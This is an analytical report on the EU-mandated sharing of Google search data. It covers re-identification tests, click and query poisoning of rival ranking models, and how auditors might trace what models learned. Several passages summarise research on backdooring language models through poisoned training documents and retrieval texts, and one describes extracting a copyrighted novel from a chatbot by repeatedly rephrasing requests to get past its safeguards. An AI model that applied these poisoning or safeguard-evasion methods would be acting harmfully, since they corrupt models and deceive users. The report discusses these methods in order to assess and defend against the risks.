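The confirmed matches were 0.094% of the targets. A match was unclear if, for instance, the searcher hadn't been signed in. The testers usually found just one mini-session per person, so even a successful match rarely revealed much of someone's search history.

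The testers identified more people when they automated the process without human review, but their matches were less reliable. With review, they identified 0.045% of their targets, and 11.3% of the matches that Alphabet could judge were correct. Without review, they identified 0.122% of their targets, but only 5.2% of the matches that Alphabet could judge were correct. An intruder who couldn't check the matches with Google would have about 21 names for every correct one.

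The work took 283 hours, or about three hours per confirmed match. At the average EU labour cost of €34.90 an hour, each match cost roughly €105, not counting the language model or Alphabet's checks. D'Entremont and colleagues don't think this would deter anyone determined to identify people.

The testers also started from a search and tried to identify who had made it. They investigated 24 mini-sessions or groups of them and found two suspected matches. Alphabet judged matches only in batches of at least ten, so it never checked these two. The study is therefore little evidence of how often an interesting search would lead to a name.

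The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, since nobody was watching for misuse and the targets had unusually detailed public profiles. It was harder in others, because the testers couldn't use a rival's own search logs, pay for databases or contact anyone. They also couldn't look for people they knew, whereas a colleague or former partner often knows things about a person that aren't in a conference programme.

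### How the threshold was built

To decide whether 0.094% was a lot, d'Entremont and colleagues compared it with a threshold of 0.47%, which they had calculated before the test. They arrived at it in four steps:

1. They started from a maximum risk of 5%, the lowest limit they found in standards for sensitive data that an organisation shares but doesn't publish.
2. They lowered this to about 1%, because a test can count only matches that someone can confirm. They assumed a 90% chance that the information about a person was free of errors and a 23% chance of being able to verify a match. This gives 5% × 0.9 × 0.23 ≈ 1%.
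3. They allowed for the chance that nobody attacks the data at all. They put the probability of a deliberate attack at 0.3 and that of a data breach at 0.126. If *V* is the share of people an attacker could identify, the condition is 1 − (1 − 0.3*V*)(1 − 0.126*V*) ≤ 0.01, which gives *V* ≈ 2.35%.
4. They assumed that five separate teams would attack the data. A simulation gave each team a limit of 0.47%, about a fifth of 2.35%.

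None of these inputs comes from experience with shared search data. The figure for breaches, for example, comes from American health records. The team describes its choices as cautious, and several could change without affecting the result. If the probability of a deliberate attack were 0.5, the threshold would be 0.32%. If an attack were certain and the other steps stayed the same, the threshold would be roughly 0.2%, still about twice the observed rate.

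The verdict would change if about half of the 761 unclear matches were right. If all of them were right, the rate would be 0.867%, but that is very unlikely because Alphabet rejected most of the matches it could judge. The verdict would also change if about 25 teams attacked the data instead of five, which d'Entremont and colleagues consider possible but not very likely. One Belgian region was above the threshold, at 0.671%, but Belgium had only one confirmed match in total, so this rate must come from one person among about 149 targets.

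The 5% starting point may be the most important assumption. If the team had started from 1%, the threshold would have been just under 0.1%, almost exactly the observed rate. The EDPB says the risk should be "insignificant" but doesn't give a number. In a population of 458 million, the 0.47% threshold equals more than two million people, and many of them might not consider that risk insignificant.

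### What the test left out

D'Entremont and colleagues chose not to look for names and other direct identifiers that Google's detectors had missed. They assumed some remained in the data, because no detector is perfect. By their calculation, a detector needs to catch at least 88% of direct identifiers to keep the risk acceptable, or 97.6% after the same corrections for errors and unverifiable matches. Tools that remove names from medical notes typically catch about 95%, and medical notes are usually tidier than search queries. The team didn't know how well Google's detectors had performed.

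Sánchez and colleagues looked for exactly these failures. They had six months of data from several countries, including 4.87 billion Irish records and a larger set from Spain, again with the final technical measures applied. They report several kinds of disclosure:

- Some people had typed their own full names together with a question about their health, relationships or work.
- Some private contact details and addresses had got past the detectors.
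- Some searches shared a distinctive detail that showed they probably came from the same person, and together they revealed where that person had been.
- Some searches in a rarely used language revealed the interests of what the researchers took to be a single visitor, whom they couldn't name.

In one exercise, a language model ranked about 421,000 Spanish records by how revealing they seemed. The researchers read the top 100 and report identifying around a dozen people. In a narrower set of 15 records, they report identifying five. The computing cost less than $50 in total. These success rates apply only to the most revealing records, so they can't be extended to the rest of the 421,000 or to the whole dataset.

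The researchers confirmed these identities using only public sources, for instance by checking that someone with the same unusual name lived in the region the search came from. Alphabet's checks on the other team's matches show that a plausible match can easily be wrong. The Commission also found that an intruder who assumes that the person named in a search typed it would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Sánchez and colleagues reply that simple text searches can find thousands of records in which people are writing about themselves. That is a good answer for the records they chose, though a relative or an assistant could still have typed some of them.

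They also found that, over six months, 18% of Irish records were unique because they contained a query that appeared only once. Comparing region, language and device type as well raised the share of unique records to 24%, and adding the date raised it to 44%. The 44% figure was almost the same for a day, a week or six months, because each new day adds new combinations.

A unique record, like the Cork chess player's, identifies someone only if an intruder can tell whose it is. The Commission doesn't count the wording of a query as a way to do this, since an intruder is unlikely to know exactly what a person typed. Sánchez and colleagues answer that the wording can contain clues to the person's identity, as it did in the AOL case. Their examples support this but don't show how many of the unique records contain such clues.

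### Why the two studies disagree

Sánchez and colleagues find that the measures meet none of the EDPB's three criteria. D'Entremont and colleagues also find gaps, especially on inference. Neither team thinks the detectors can catch everything, but the teams disagree about whether the remaining risk is small enough.

D'Entremont and colleagues treat risk as a product:

risk = P(attack) × P(identification if there is an attack).

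Contracts, audits and isolated computing systems lower the first probability, while changing the data lowers the second. A small chance of identification can be acceptable if attacks are unlikely. The team measures the chance of identification as an average over its targets. Ted, who helped design the measures, similarly accepts that a few unusual records may identify someone, as long as this happens rarely or with a lot of uncertainty, and other safeguards deal with the remaining risk.

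Sánchez and colleagues want the data anonymised so that nobody can identify a searcher with certainty, because a contract can't stop a dishonest employee or protect data that have already leaked. They argue that anonymisation is mainly meant to protect people with unusual records, who don't show up in an average. They would apply k-anonymity to the whole record, including the query, so that an intruder would have at best a 1 in *k* chance of identifying the searcher. Google's first dataset, which applied thresholds to whole queries, shows how much useful data this can remove, though the researchers believe that altering queries instead of deleting them would lose less.

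The results are compatible. D'Entremont and colleagues measured how often they could find people chosen in advance and left out the names that the detectors had missed, while Sánchez and colleagues searched for those names. The risk may well be tiny for most people but high for those who typed their full name next to an illness. The first study therefore provides better evidence about typical targets of the kind it chose, and the second about the worst cases. If the final EDPB guidelines still require the risk to be insignificant for every person, the worst cases will matter more.

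### The interests behind the evidence

All four teams depended on Alphabet for their data.

| Test | Data | Who checked the matches | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's engineers | Alphabet | Alphabet, with a later review by the Commission | Alphabet |
| The Commission's experts | Alphabet | The experts | European Commission |
| d'Entremont and colleagues | Alphabet | Alphabet | Alphabet |
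| Sánchez and colleagues | Alphabet | The researchers, from public sources | Alphabet covered expenses; some public grants |

Alphabet benefits if the measures look unsafe, because stricter anonymisation would leave its rivals with less useful data. The main result of d'Entremont and colleagues is more credible because it goes against that interest and because Alphabet had no part in designing the study. The findings of Sánchez and colleagues favour Alphabet, so the lack of an outside check on their matches matters more, though the findings may still be right. The researchers state that their views aren't necessarily Alphabet's.

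Both teams also included someone who had already taken a position on the April draft. David Sánchez had criticised it in a joint MediaLaws article with Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon, who co-wrote the other study. The Commission's side has a similar problem, because Ted worked on both designing and testing the measures.

The Commission and Alphabet also disagreed about access to the data. The Commission's experts asked for data on 11 February. According to the Commission, they could not use it properly until 8 April, after problems with Alphabet's computing system. Alphabet replied that it had never meant the system for privacy testing and that its own outside experts had used it without difficulty.

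The public consultation is weaker evidence than any of the tests. According to the decision, Alphabet paid several respondents and also had current or recent connections, such as funding, membership or employment, with at least 18 of those it had contacted. Alphabet reviewed some responses before their authors submitted them and seems to have suggested changes to others. It also sent at least 15 organisations an infographic claiming that the measures would release data "in the wild", although only audited companies under contract can receive the data. The Commission wrote that even unpaid respondents might have hoped for paid work later.

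### Traceable records and untraceable people

AOL's pseudonyms exposed people, but they also preserved provenance by showing which searches came from the same source. If 500 clicks in Google's shared data favour one website, an auditor with a code for each user could tell whether they came from 500 people or from one person clicking 500 times. Without the codes, the two cases may look the same, and the auditor has to rely on Google to have removed the false clicks.

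Other details present the same conflict. Google removes the exact time so that intruders can't match records with other logs, but the time would help an auditor match a shared record with Google's original. The address behind an advertisement or the full sequence of someone's searches would explain why the person clicked on a result, but either could also help reveal who the person was. Even the date, which Google keeps, raises the share of unique Irish records from 24% to 44%.

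Google itself can still trace some of the records back to user accounts. Alphabet had to do this with mini-sessions in the test data to check the suspected matches. Of the 6,878 mini-sessions, it couldn't trace 1,238 because the searcher hadn't been signed in, and another 566 because there was a problem with the data or the user had asked for deletion. It is unclear whether Google will keep a way to trace the data it sends to recipients, or for how long.

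The study by d'Entremont and colleagues faced the same conflict. To protect the people the study had targeted, its ethics board allowed the team to receive only totals from Alphabet. The researchers know that 93 of their matches were right, but not which ones, so no one outside Alphabet can check the matches.

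## Could false clicks and queries poison the models trained on shared data?

False clicks and queries could in principle poison these models, because ranking models are trained using clicks as evidence of what people prefer, and bots can generate clicks. Nobody had publicly reported such an attack through a mandated feed by early December 2026, but this is weak evidence of safety because hardly any data had been shared by then. Most of what follows is inferred from the published rules, arithmetic and experiments on other kinds of data.

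Bad records could enter at three points. Someone could fake searches and clicks on Google before Google collects the data. Someone with access could alter the files while Google sends them or a recipient stores them. Or Google itself could supply poor data, by accident or to avoid helping its competitors.

### Fake activity on Google

Search engines have long had to deal with fake clicks. The US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a trial exhibit from the American case, contains notes of a conversation between Nayak and an expert witness. According to the notes, Google avoids training models simply to predict clicks, because clicks are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to what improves the service. Google was fighting the proposed remedies at the time and had reasons to stress the dangers of sharing, but this point is hardly controversial.

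Google still uses clicks through its Navboost signal, which measures how often people click on a page for a given query, by location and device type, over the latest 13 months. But Google combines more than 100 raw signals, and the others limit the damage that false clicks can do. A European recipient gets the clicks without most of those signals. False clicks that barely affect Google's own rankings could therefore distort a rival's model that relies more heavily on clicks.

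Genuine clicks can mislead too. Suppose a worthless site tricks Google into ranking it first for "jaguar habitat". Many people will click it just because it is at the top, and a filter for invalid traffic should keep those clicks because real people made them. The US Department of Justice exhibit describes an early Google signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. The signal favoured whatever Google already ranked highly, until an engineer corrected it for position. European recipients can make a similar correction because the records include each result's position. They can also see how soon people returned to the results page, which would often expose the worthless site.

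### What a recipient can't check

To find fake clicks, a search engine typically looks for many clicks that share an account, a network address, a device or unnatural timing. Google removes the details needed for such checks before it shares the data, so recipients can't run them.

The contract also makes false queries harder to detect. PPC Land reports that recipients may not try to work out which records came from the same person by comparing wording or behaviour, beyond the mini-sessions that Google provides. But comparing behaviour is also how an engineer would find a machine that had made hundreds of searches. A recipient that tried this would risk breaking the contract even if the ban protects only people, because it can't know whether a person or a machine made the searches until it has grouped the records.

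Recipients can still look for oddities in the totals by comparing a site's share of the clicks for a query with its share on other days, in other regions or on other types of device. Suppose a site normally gets 2% of the clicks for a query, and false clicks raise this to 40% on three days in a 30-day month. The average of the daily shares rises to 5.8%, but the median stays at 2%, so the burst would not affect a model trained on medians. Using medians fails if the attacker spreads the clicks evenly over the month. It also discards genuine surges of interest, for instance when a small site breaks a big story.

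### What the 50-user rule blocks

The Commission designed the allow list to protect privacy, but the list also makes some attacks harder. A record can be shared only if more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each entity in its query, so an attacker who wanted to introduce an invented brand name would need at least 51 accounts. Once the name met that threshold, it would stay on the list for five years, and the rule would no longer limit how many records could contain it. The published descriptions don't make clear whether Google removes invalid traffic before it counts the users. If it doesn't, even accounts that its own systems recognise as fake could count towards the threshold.

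The rule checks the words in a query but not the clicks that follow, so it doesn't stop false clicks on queries made of common words.

| False record | Extra signed-in users needed to pass the rule |
|---|---|
| A click on a result for "jaguar habitat" | 0 |
| A query that combines common words in a new way | 0 |
| A query with a name that 45 signed-in users have searched for | 6 |
| A query with an invented word | 51 |

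An attacker might not need an account for the first two, because the shared data include searches by people who weren't signed in.

Google's first dataset was harder to poison with rare queries. Its 30-user rule applied to the whole query, so one person inventing queries would have had no effect. The new rule allows unusual combinations of common words, which keeps rare genuine queries in the dataset but also lets in false ones. But according to PPC Land, the first dataset still contained clicks that Google's own click-spam systems would have flagged.

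Rare queries are also the easiest to distort. In the ranking model described earlier, the probability that a user prefers the encyclopedia article to the car maker's site depends on the difference between their scores. If the model learned from the clicks on one query alone, and *A* people chose the article while *M* chose the car maker, its best estimate of the article's lead would be

ln(*A* / *M*).

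If a popular query has 60,000 clicks for the article and 40,000 for the car maker, the article leads by ln(1.5), or about 0.405. Ten false clicks for the car maker leave this figure unchanged to three decimal places, and an attacker would need more than 20,000 to reverse the order. If a rare query has 12 clicks for the article and eight for the car maker, the lead is also 0.405, but ten false clicks change it to ln(12/18), or −0.405, and move the car maker's site to the top.

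Most distinct queries come from a single user, so they have even less genuine data behind them. For such a query, one false record can match all the genuine data. A ranking model learns from similar queries together, so records about other animals would help to correct a false click on "jaguar habitat", though how much depends on the model. Even so, the rare queries that make Google's data most valuable to its rivals also have the fewest genuine clicks to outweigh a false one.

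Other privacy rules provide some protection. The group rule withholds fake searches with a rare combination of language, country and device. The length limit restricts how much text an attacker can put into a query. The delay of at least seven days gives Google time to catch fraud that its fastest checks missed, and makes it harder to influence another search engine's results about a current event. The delay offers much less protection for questions people ask all year, such as which medicine or mattress to buy.

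### Google's own filters

Since recipients can do so little, they depend mainly on Google to remove false activity. The decision requires Google to exclude invalid queries, views, clicks and ranking data using the methods it uses in its ordinary business, as far as this is technically possible and doesn't add to the cost of sharing. Google must also explain the process to recipients who ask, but it can leave out business secrets.

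Google's filters are probably better than anything a small search engine could build. Google handles around 90% of searches in Europe and can examine the accounts, addresses and times that it later removes from the shared data. A small engine receives far fewer attacks, so it has less data for learning to recognise them. Although recipients can't run their own checks on the removed details, many may still get cleaner data than they could have produced themselves.

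Alphabet made three objections, according to PPC Land. It said that its spam filters are a significant investment, that explaining them to recipients would outsource the Commission's job of monitoring compliance, and that removing invalid traffic from frequently shared data would help recipients defeat its protections against scraping (the automated copying of search results). The scraping concern is plausible, because someone who had generated automated traffic could look for it in the shared files, and any gaps would suggest what Google had detected.

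PPC Land reports no direct answer from the Commission to the scraping argument, but several of the final rules reduce the risk. The exemption for business secrets limits what Google has to explain, and only audited companies receive the data. Because of the delay, a scraper would learn the result at least a week late. A missing record is also hard to interpret, because Google may have withheld it for its length or for containing a rare word. But a dishonest recipient would get a new batch every day, so it could gradually learn something about the filters.

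The Commission revised the rule after the consultation because third parties had warned that Google could use the removal of invalid traffic as an excuse to exclude useful data. The revised rule requires Google to use its usual methods for removing such traffic.

### Spam scores in the American case

The American judgment reveals more about Google's defences, because it requires Google to share a spam score for every page in its index. Google opposes this in its appeal. According to a summary of the filings by Stan Ventures, a search marketing agency, Google says it must keep its methods and assessments secret to fight spam. If the scores leaked, attackers could find pages that Google considers low risk, break into those sites and replace the content with deceptive material.

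*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, showed that this kind of substitution can also affect training data. The researchers examined datasets that consisted largely of web addresses. The content at an address can change after the dataset's creators have checked it and before a developer downloads it. The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. They also studied datasets built from periodic copies of sites such as Wikipedia, where a false edit only has to last until the next copy is made.

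The first weakness applies to Google's index data. A recipient gets a list of addresses with scores and fetches the pages later, so a low spam score reflects only Google's assessment of an earlier version. The recipient should therefore check each page again after fetching it. The second weakness could affect the American user data, which Google may release only twice in six years. If everyone knew in advance which weeks a release would cover, an attacker could concentrate false activity in those weeks. Europe's data is shared in daily batches, so an attacker would have no particular weeks to target.

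The plaintiffs disagreed about the danger, arguing in a heading of a U.S. Department of Justice filing that their index-sharing proposal would help competitors "Without Undue Burden Or Risk Of Reverse Engineering". The judge kept the spam score in the final judgment. MLex reported that he refused a stay in May 2026. The refusal was based on timing, so it didn't settle whether the harm was real.

Google's concern has some technical support. In the US Department of Justice exhibit, Nayak estimated that even a few hundred query-result combinations would let a competitor approximate some of Google's signals. Scores for the whole index should give anyone who obtained them plenty of data to imitate the spam score. But Nayak was talking about ranking, and a copy of the scores would become less useful as Google updated its methods. The scores would also help honest recipients, especially small ones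 with weak spam detection, keep deceptive pages out of their own indexes. The disclosure therefore seems reasonable if recipients can keep the scores secure, but much harder to defend otherwise.

### Tampering with the files

Someone who altered the files at Google before delivery could affect every recipient, while changes to a recipient's stored copy would normally affect only that recipient. The European contract requires recipients to encrypt the data in transit and in storage, limit access to staff who need it, use login methods that resist phishing, and log every access. The audits must also cover the controls that protect the data from unauthorized changes.

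These measures would make tampering difficult, though most of them also serve to prevent leaks. The retention periods leave a small gap, because recipients may keep the data for 13 months but only have to keep the access logs for one year. If an employee altered a new batch in its first few days, the log of that change could be deleted before the batch was, and a model trained on the batch could still be in use after both were gone. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, would reveal the change if the recipient had stored the original code safely.

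Data can also get mixed up without an attack. For instance, the artificial queries in the test file, Sample B, have to represent the real dataset faithfully, so an engineer who later trained a model on them by mistake might not notice anything wrong with the records. A clear label on the file would prevent most such mistakes.

### A supplier with a reason to send poor data

The incentives that could make Google slow to share the data could also lead it to make the data less useful, as Wolters Kluwer's commentary on the decision points out. If the price were based on the data's value, Google would lose revenue by supplying bad data. The Commission's price covers little more than the cost of supply, so Google would have little revenue to lose.

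Ted, the Commission's paid adviser, goes further in explaining why Google's first dataset was so poor. PPC Land quotes him as writing that Google "could have done much better if they wanted to", given its expertise. He knows that expertise well because he once led Google's anonymisation consulting team, but his view of Google's motives is an inference. There is no public evidence that Google has deliberately put false records into shared data.

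Excessive filtering is a more realistic concern than invented clicks, because Google could defend it as caution. It can also distort the data even when every remaining record is true. Suppose 60 people click on a large site and 40 on a small one, and a filter wrongly removes half of the small site's clicks. The large site's share of clicks rises from 60% to 75%. Removing half of all the clicks at random would leave the expected share at 60%, and the recipient would just have less data.

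Too little filtering would also harm recipients and would be even harder for them to prove. Google could keep its best fraud checks for its own ranking systems and claim that applying them to the shared files was technically impossible. The quarterly reports might not reveal this, because they describe the privacy measures and the detectors for personal data.

The Commission is better placed to find out. Because Google must use its ordinary methods, the Commission could ask what share of a day's clicks Google discarded for its own purposes and what share it removed from the shared batch for the same reason. A large difference in either direction would need an explanation. Google also risks a large fine for non-compliance if it sabotages the data.

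### What the experiments show

In the best-known recent experiment, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Alexandra Souly and colleagues trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They added documents to the training data that were designed to make a model produce gibberish whenever its prompt contained a certain phrase. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier research had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

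The number 250 doesn't apply to click records. The poisoned documents contained about 1,700 tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), while an English query within the Irish limit of 58 characters has perhaps 15. The result matters more for the United States than for Europe, because only the American rules seem to allow recipients to train a chatbot's language model on the data. Even there, the text would consist mostly of short queries.

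A likely explanation for this result is that the clean documents didn't contain the attacker's phrase, so adding more of them did nothing to contradict what the model had learned about it. Rare queries may be vulnerable for the same reason. If only 20 of the billions of records in Google's European data concern a particular query, the rest may do little to protect it from poisoning. This is an inference from a different kind of model, though, and a ranking model that learns from similar queries could be harder to poison.

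*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023), by Jinhang Zuo and colleagues, examines a closer case, in which a system shows a list, observes the clicks and immediately adjusts the next list. In the long run, the attacks made the system choose the attacker's item almost every time. The number of falsified clicks grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round approached zero. The attacks worked in theory and in experiments with synthetic and real data.

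Those attackers could alter the feedback in each round, and the system learned from it at once. Someone targeting a recipient of Google's data under the European scheme would instead have to get past Google's filters, wait at least a week, and guess how each recipient trains its models. The study therefore shows that learning from clicks is vulnerable in principle, but not how many false clicks an attacker would need under the European scheme.

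Other experiments target grounding. In *PoisonedRAG* (2024), Wei Zou and colleagues added five malicious texts per question to a collection of millions, and the language model then gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. Baolei Zhang and colleagues reported in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) that one text per question could be enough. Google's shared data contain no page text, so an attacker could not plant such a text in them directly. But recipients use the data to decide which sites to crawl and which pages to rank highly, so false clicks could help get a malicious page into a chatbot's index. The page would still have to outrank legitimate ones there.

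Ordinary tests may miss a successful attack. Daniel Alber and colleagues found in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) that replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors, yet the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A ranking model could similarly score well on average while favouring one site for a few hundred queries. The European contract requires recipients to test their models before release, but that test checks whether a model reproduces data that could identify users. Recipients would have to add their own tests for manipulation, for example by having people judge the results for queries where the shared data recently changed a page's rank.

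### Several models on one feed

If several search engines train on the same records, one successful attack on Google's filters could affect all of them. Suppose four engines each rely on their own logs, and a campaign of false clicks has an independent 5% chance of getting past each engine's filter. The chance that it affects at least one engine is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, but the chance that it affects all four is one in 160,000. If all four instead rely on Google's data and Google's filter also fails 5% of the time, both chances are 5%.

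On average, 0.2 engines are fooled in either case. Sharing makes a failure less likely, but any failure that does occur affects every engine. If Google's filter fails only 2% of the time, the average falls to 0.08 engines, which is the best argument for relying on it. But when that filter fails, a user who suspects a bad result and tries another search engine could find the same result there, and might take the agreement as confirmation.

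Sharing also increases the reward for a successful attack, because false clicks on Google could influence its rivals with no extra effort from the attacker. The increase may be modest, since Google's market share already makes it the main target. Google has to protect its own rankings from the same clicks, so it has a reason to keep its filters strong even if it doesn't want to help its competitors.

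Recipients can give Google's records less weight for queries where they have enough clicks of their own. A small engine will rarely have enough for unusual queries, though, and the contract prevents it from querying the two sets of records together. If its licence allows the comparison, it could still train a separate model on each set and look for queries where their rankings differ sharply. Recipients could also warn one another about suspicious activity, but they may not disclose any of the data to third parties. A useful warning would need to include the query and the site, which might breach the contract.

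## Can an auditor establish what a model learned from the shared data?

If a recipient keeps honest records, an auditor should be able to establish which models the recipient trained on Google's data. The auditor would find it much harder to show what a model learned from the data, or to prove that a company used the data if it denies doing so. The European contract deals mainly with records and security. Tests on the models could fill some of the gaps, but most need help from Google or the developer being examined.

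### The records a recipient must keep

The European rules require the recipient to keep the data in a segregated environment, an isolated computing system that the recipient controls. PPC Land reports that subcontractors must work inside the same environment and that staff may not download data to their own computers.

The recipient must log every access and attribute it to a person or a system. It must also document the automated systems that use the data, its main processing operations, and any models it trains on the data, along with their test results. An auditor examining the ranking model that learned from the student's tap on the "jaguar" article could therefore find out when a training program read the data, who started the program and which model it produced. These records would be good evidence that the model used Google's data, but they wouldn't show how the data changed the model's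 rankings.

To find out what a model learned from the shared data, an auditor could retrain it without some of the data and compare the results. This requires the original code, the settings and a list of the daily batches used in training. PPC Land's account of the contract mentions no duty to keep any of these. A careful recipient would keep them anyway, since its engineers need them to investigate faults, but another could meet the documentation duty with far fewer records.

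The one-year limit on access logs can also leave gaps in the evidence, because the regular audit covers at least 12 months of operation. An auditor who starts examining the previous calendar year in February could find that the recipient has already deleted that year's January logs. The recipient can avoid this by keeping logs longer or by letting the auditor collect evidence during the year.

### Who tests the model before release

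Accounts differ on who must carry out the privacy test before a recipient releases a model. Wolters Kluwer reads paragraph 54 of the annex as requiring Alphabet to submit the evaluation, while PPC Land describes it as the recipient's job.

PPC Land's version is much more likely. Paragraph 54 belongs to the contractual measures, which oblige Alphabet to put certain terms into its contracts with recipients. Wolters Kluwer itself describes paragraph 49, on the segregated environment, the same way. Alphabet also won't have the recipients' models, and competitors are unlikely to want to hand them over. So the recipient tests its own model and files the result with its other documentation, where an auditor can look at it.

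The check matters more for models that produce text, such as autocomplete models, than for ranking models, which produce scores and so can't reproduce a query. If someone types "grand prix attack" and an autocomplete model completes it with one person's long and unusual query, the model has reproduced a record.

How much a tester finds depends partly on how hard the tester tries. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed Ahmed, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tried to make commercial chatbots reproduce whole books. They recovered about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, after getting around its safeguards, and about 4% from GPT-4.1 before it refused to continue. They got past the safeguards by varying a request many times, so a tester who asked only once might have concluded that neither model could reproduce the book.

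Search records should be harder to extract than a famous novel, which probably appears many times in the training data. But even a thorough check for extractable records would address only privacy, because a model can pass it and still derive most of its rankings from Google's data.

### What the assurance reports cover

The contract also requires regular audits by an independent practitioner, who writes an assurance report under ISAE 3000 (the international standard for assurance on matters other than financial accounts) or an equivalent standard. The practitioner must give reasonable assurance, which is a positive conclusion made with high but not absolute confidence. The European Commission didn't consider limited assurance sufficient. In a limited assurance report, the practitioner states only that they found nothing to suggest a problem.

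According to PPC Land, the practitioner examines whether the recipient has credible plans to develop its own search engine with the data, whether its controls ensure that it keeps to the permitted uses, and whether its controls protect the data from leaks and tampering. There are two kinds of report:

- **Level 1** comes before access. It covers the recipient's plans and the design of its controls, since the controls have no data to protect yet.
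- **Level 2** comes during access. It covers the plans again and whether the controls have worked in practice, based on tests and samples.

To save effort, the practitioner must take existing security certifications into account where they cover the same ground.

The April draft would have allowed 15 months between the Level 1 report and the first Level 2 report. Alphabet wanted six, arguing that a recipient could otherwise misuse the data for a long time before anyone noticed. The European Commission now requires the first compliance audit within six months of the start of processing, and further audits at least once a year. The first Level 2 report may be based on three months of operation, but later ones must be based on at least 12. Alphabet also asked for the right to order an extra audit if it had a good-faith suspicion of a breach. The published measures give the Commission the power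 to order one, which seems wiser because Alphabet competes with the companies being audited.

Samples can easily miss rare breaches. Suppose a recipient runs 1,000 training jobs in a year and ten of them break the rules. An auditor who examines 25 jobs at random has about a 22% chance of finding at least one of the ten. An experienced auditor would concentrate on the riskiest jobs, but would need to know which ones they are.

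A favourable report also gives little information about the models. A practitioner might confirm that the recipient tested each model before release and that only authorised engineers could start a training job. None of the three subjects requires anyone to find out why a model's output favours one website over another.

### When a model leaves the environment

A ranking model must eventually leave the segregated environment to serve users, and the contract provides for this by requiring a check before deployment. But PPC Land reports that the audit covers only the dataset, "anything derived from it inside the segregated environment", the people and subcontractors who handle the data, and those who plan and fund the search engine's development. The auditor must exclude any of the recipient's units that have no access to the data, provided the recipient can show that it has kept them separate.

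The audit's scope is narrow for good reasons. A large AI company may have thousands of engineers who never touch Google's data, and auditing all of them would be expensive and would expose trade secrets. The narrow scope also makes the rules affordable for small search engines. But the audit can therefore stop at the point where the model starts to affect other products.

Suppose the recipient's search team releases its ranking model to the rest of the company. The chatbot team, which has never had access to Google's data, downloads the model and uses it to prepare training data for a new language model. The search team has documented its ranking model correctly, and the chatbot team has nothing to document because it hasn't trained anything on that data. The auditor could approve the arrangement without learning that the new language model exists.

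### Does the ban cover data made by a search model?

According to Ted, the ban on training general-purpose models also covers fine-tuning them. Recipients may not use the data for consumer profiling or advertising, or to systematically copy Google's results.

Even the direct case can be unclear. A recipient might fine-tune a freely available general-purpose language model on Google's data solely to rewrite badly phrased queries. Query analysis is a permitted use, so this seems to be allowed. But the recipient has fine-tuned a general-purpose model, and the result may still be able to write poems or computer code. The recipient would be safer building a small model that can only rewrite queries.

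The chatbot team's case is harder because its language model never processes Google's records. The team could use the search model to prepare training data by scoring a billion web pages and keeping only the best, labeling which of two pages answers a question better, or rewriting millions of queries for the language model to imitate. Developers call it distillation when one model learns to reproduce another's outputs.

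The published terms don't specify whether the ban covers such derived data. The best argument that it does is that the recipient may use the data only to improve its search services. A company that built a ranking model mainly to produce training data for a general-purpose model would be using Google's data for another purpose, and a regulator could fairly call that circumvention.

On the other hand, the contract's main prohibitions concern the dataset. A score that a model gives to a web page isn't a copy of anything in the dataset, and the recipient is free to use its search engine in a chatbot. Reading the ban broadly would also cause practical problems. In *Search-R1* (2025), Bowen Jin and colleagues trained language models to use a search engine by letting them write queries, read the results and try to answer a question, then rewarding correct answers. A recipient that trained its chatbot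 this way with its own improved search engine would be training a general-purpose model partly on results shaped by Google's data. A broad reading would prohibit this, even though improving the chatbot's use of search is close to what the Commission wants recipients to do.

A ban on all derived data would stop recipients from training their chatbots with their own search engines, but a ban that didn't cover derived data would be easy to get around. The terms probably forbid a deliberate scheme to pass Google's data on through a search model, and probably let a recipient train its chatbot with the improved search engine. It is unclear whether they allow cases in between, such as using the ranking model to select web pages for training. Google can't settle these cases by adding a clause to its licence, because it may impose only the contract terms in the decision.

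In the United States, derived data could also reach other developers through the sale of search results. An auditor there would start without a required record of trained models and would depend even more on testing them.

### Which tests need help?

Researchers have developed several ways to link a model to its training data. These methods differ in what they can show and whose help they require.

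| Test | What it could show | Help from Google | Help from the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A particular record was probably in the training data | The record | The model's scores, and often its training details |
| Dataset inference | A large set of records was probably in the training data | The records and a comparable set it never shared | The model's scores |
| Canaries | The developer used a dataset that contained planted records | Planting the records | None, if the effect is visible in the public product |
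| Output tracing | Which training records resemble or influenced an output | None | The training data, and usually the weights |
| Cryptographic proof | The model came from a stated set of files | Signatures on its files | A full record of the training |

An auditor with a contractual right to inspect the recipient may get the developer's help, but someone who suspects a company outside the scheme of using leaked data usually won't.

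### Testing for one record

Membership inference uses the fact that models tend to do slightly better on examples they trained on. The usual measure is the loss, which is low when the model considers the example probable. For a model that gives an example the probability *p*, the loss is

−ln *p*.

Suppose a ranking model trained without the student's tap scores the encyclopedia article 0.9 higher than the car maker's site. It estimates a 71.1% chance that a user prefers the article, and its loss on the tap is 0.341. Suppose training on the tap raises the difference to 1.0, which is a very generous assumption for one tap among millions. The estimate rises to 73.1% and the loss falls to 0.313.

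The simplest test is to pick a cut-off, such as 0.32, and classify any record with a lower loss as training data. This test can't distinguish records the model was trained on from records that are easy to predict. Most people who search for "jaguar habitat" want the animal, so a model can predict their clicks well even if it has never seen Google's data.

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described a better method in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2022). The tester trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and calculates

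Λ = P(observed loss | record used) / P(observed loss | record not used).

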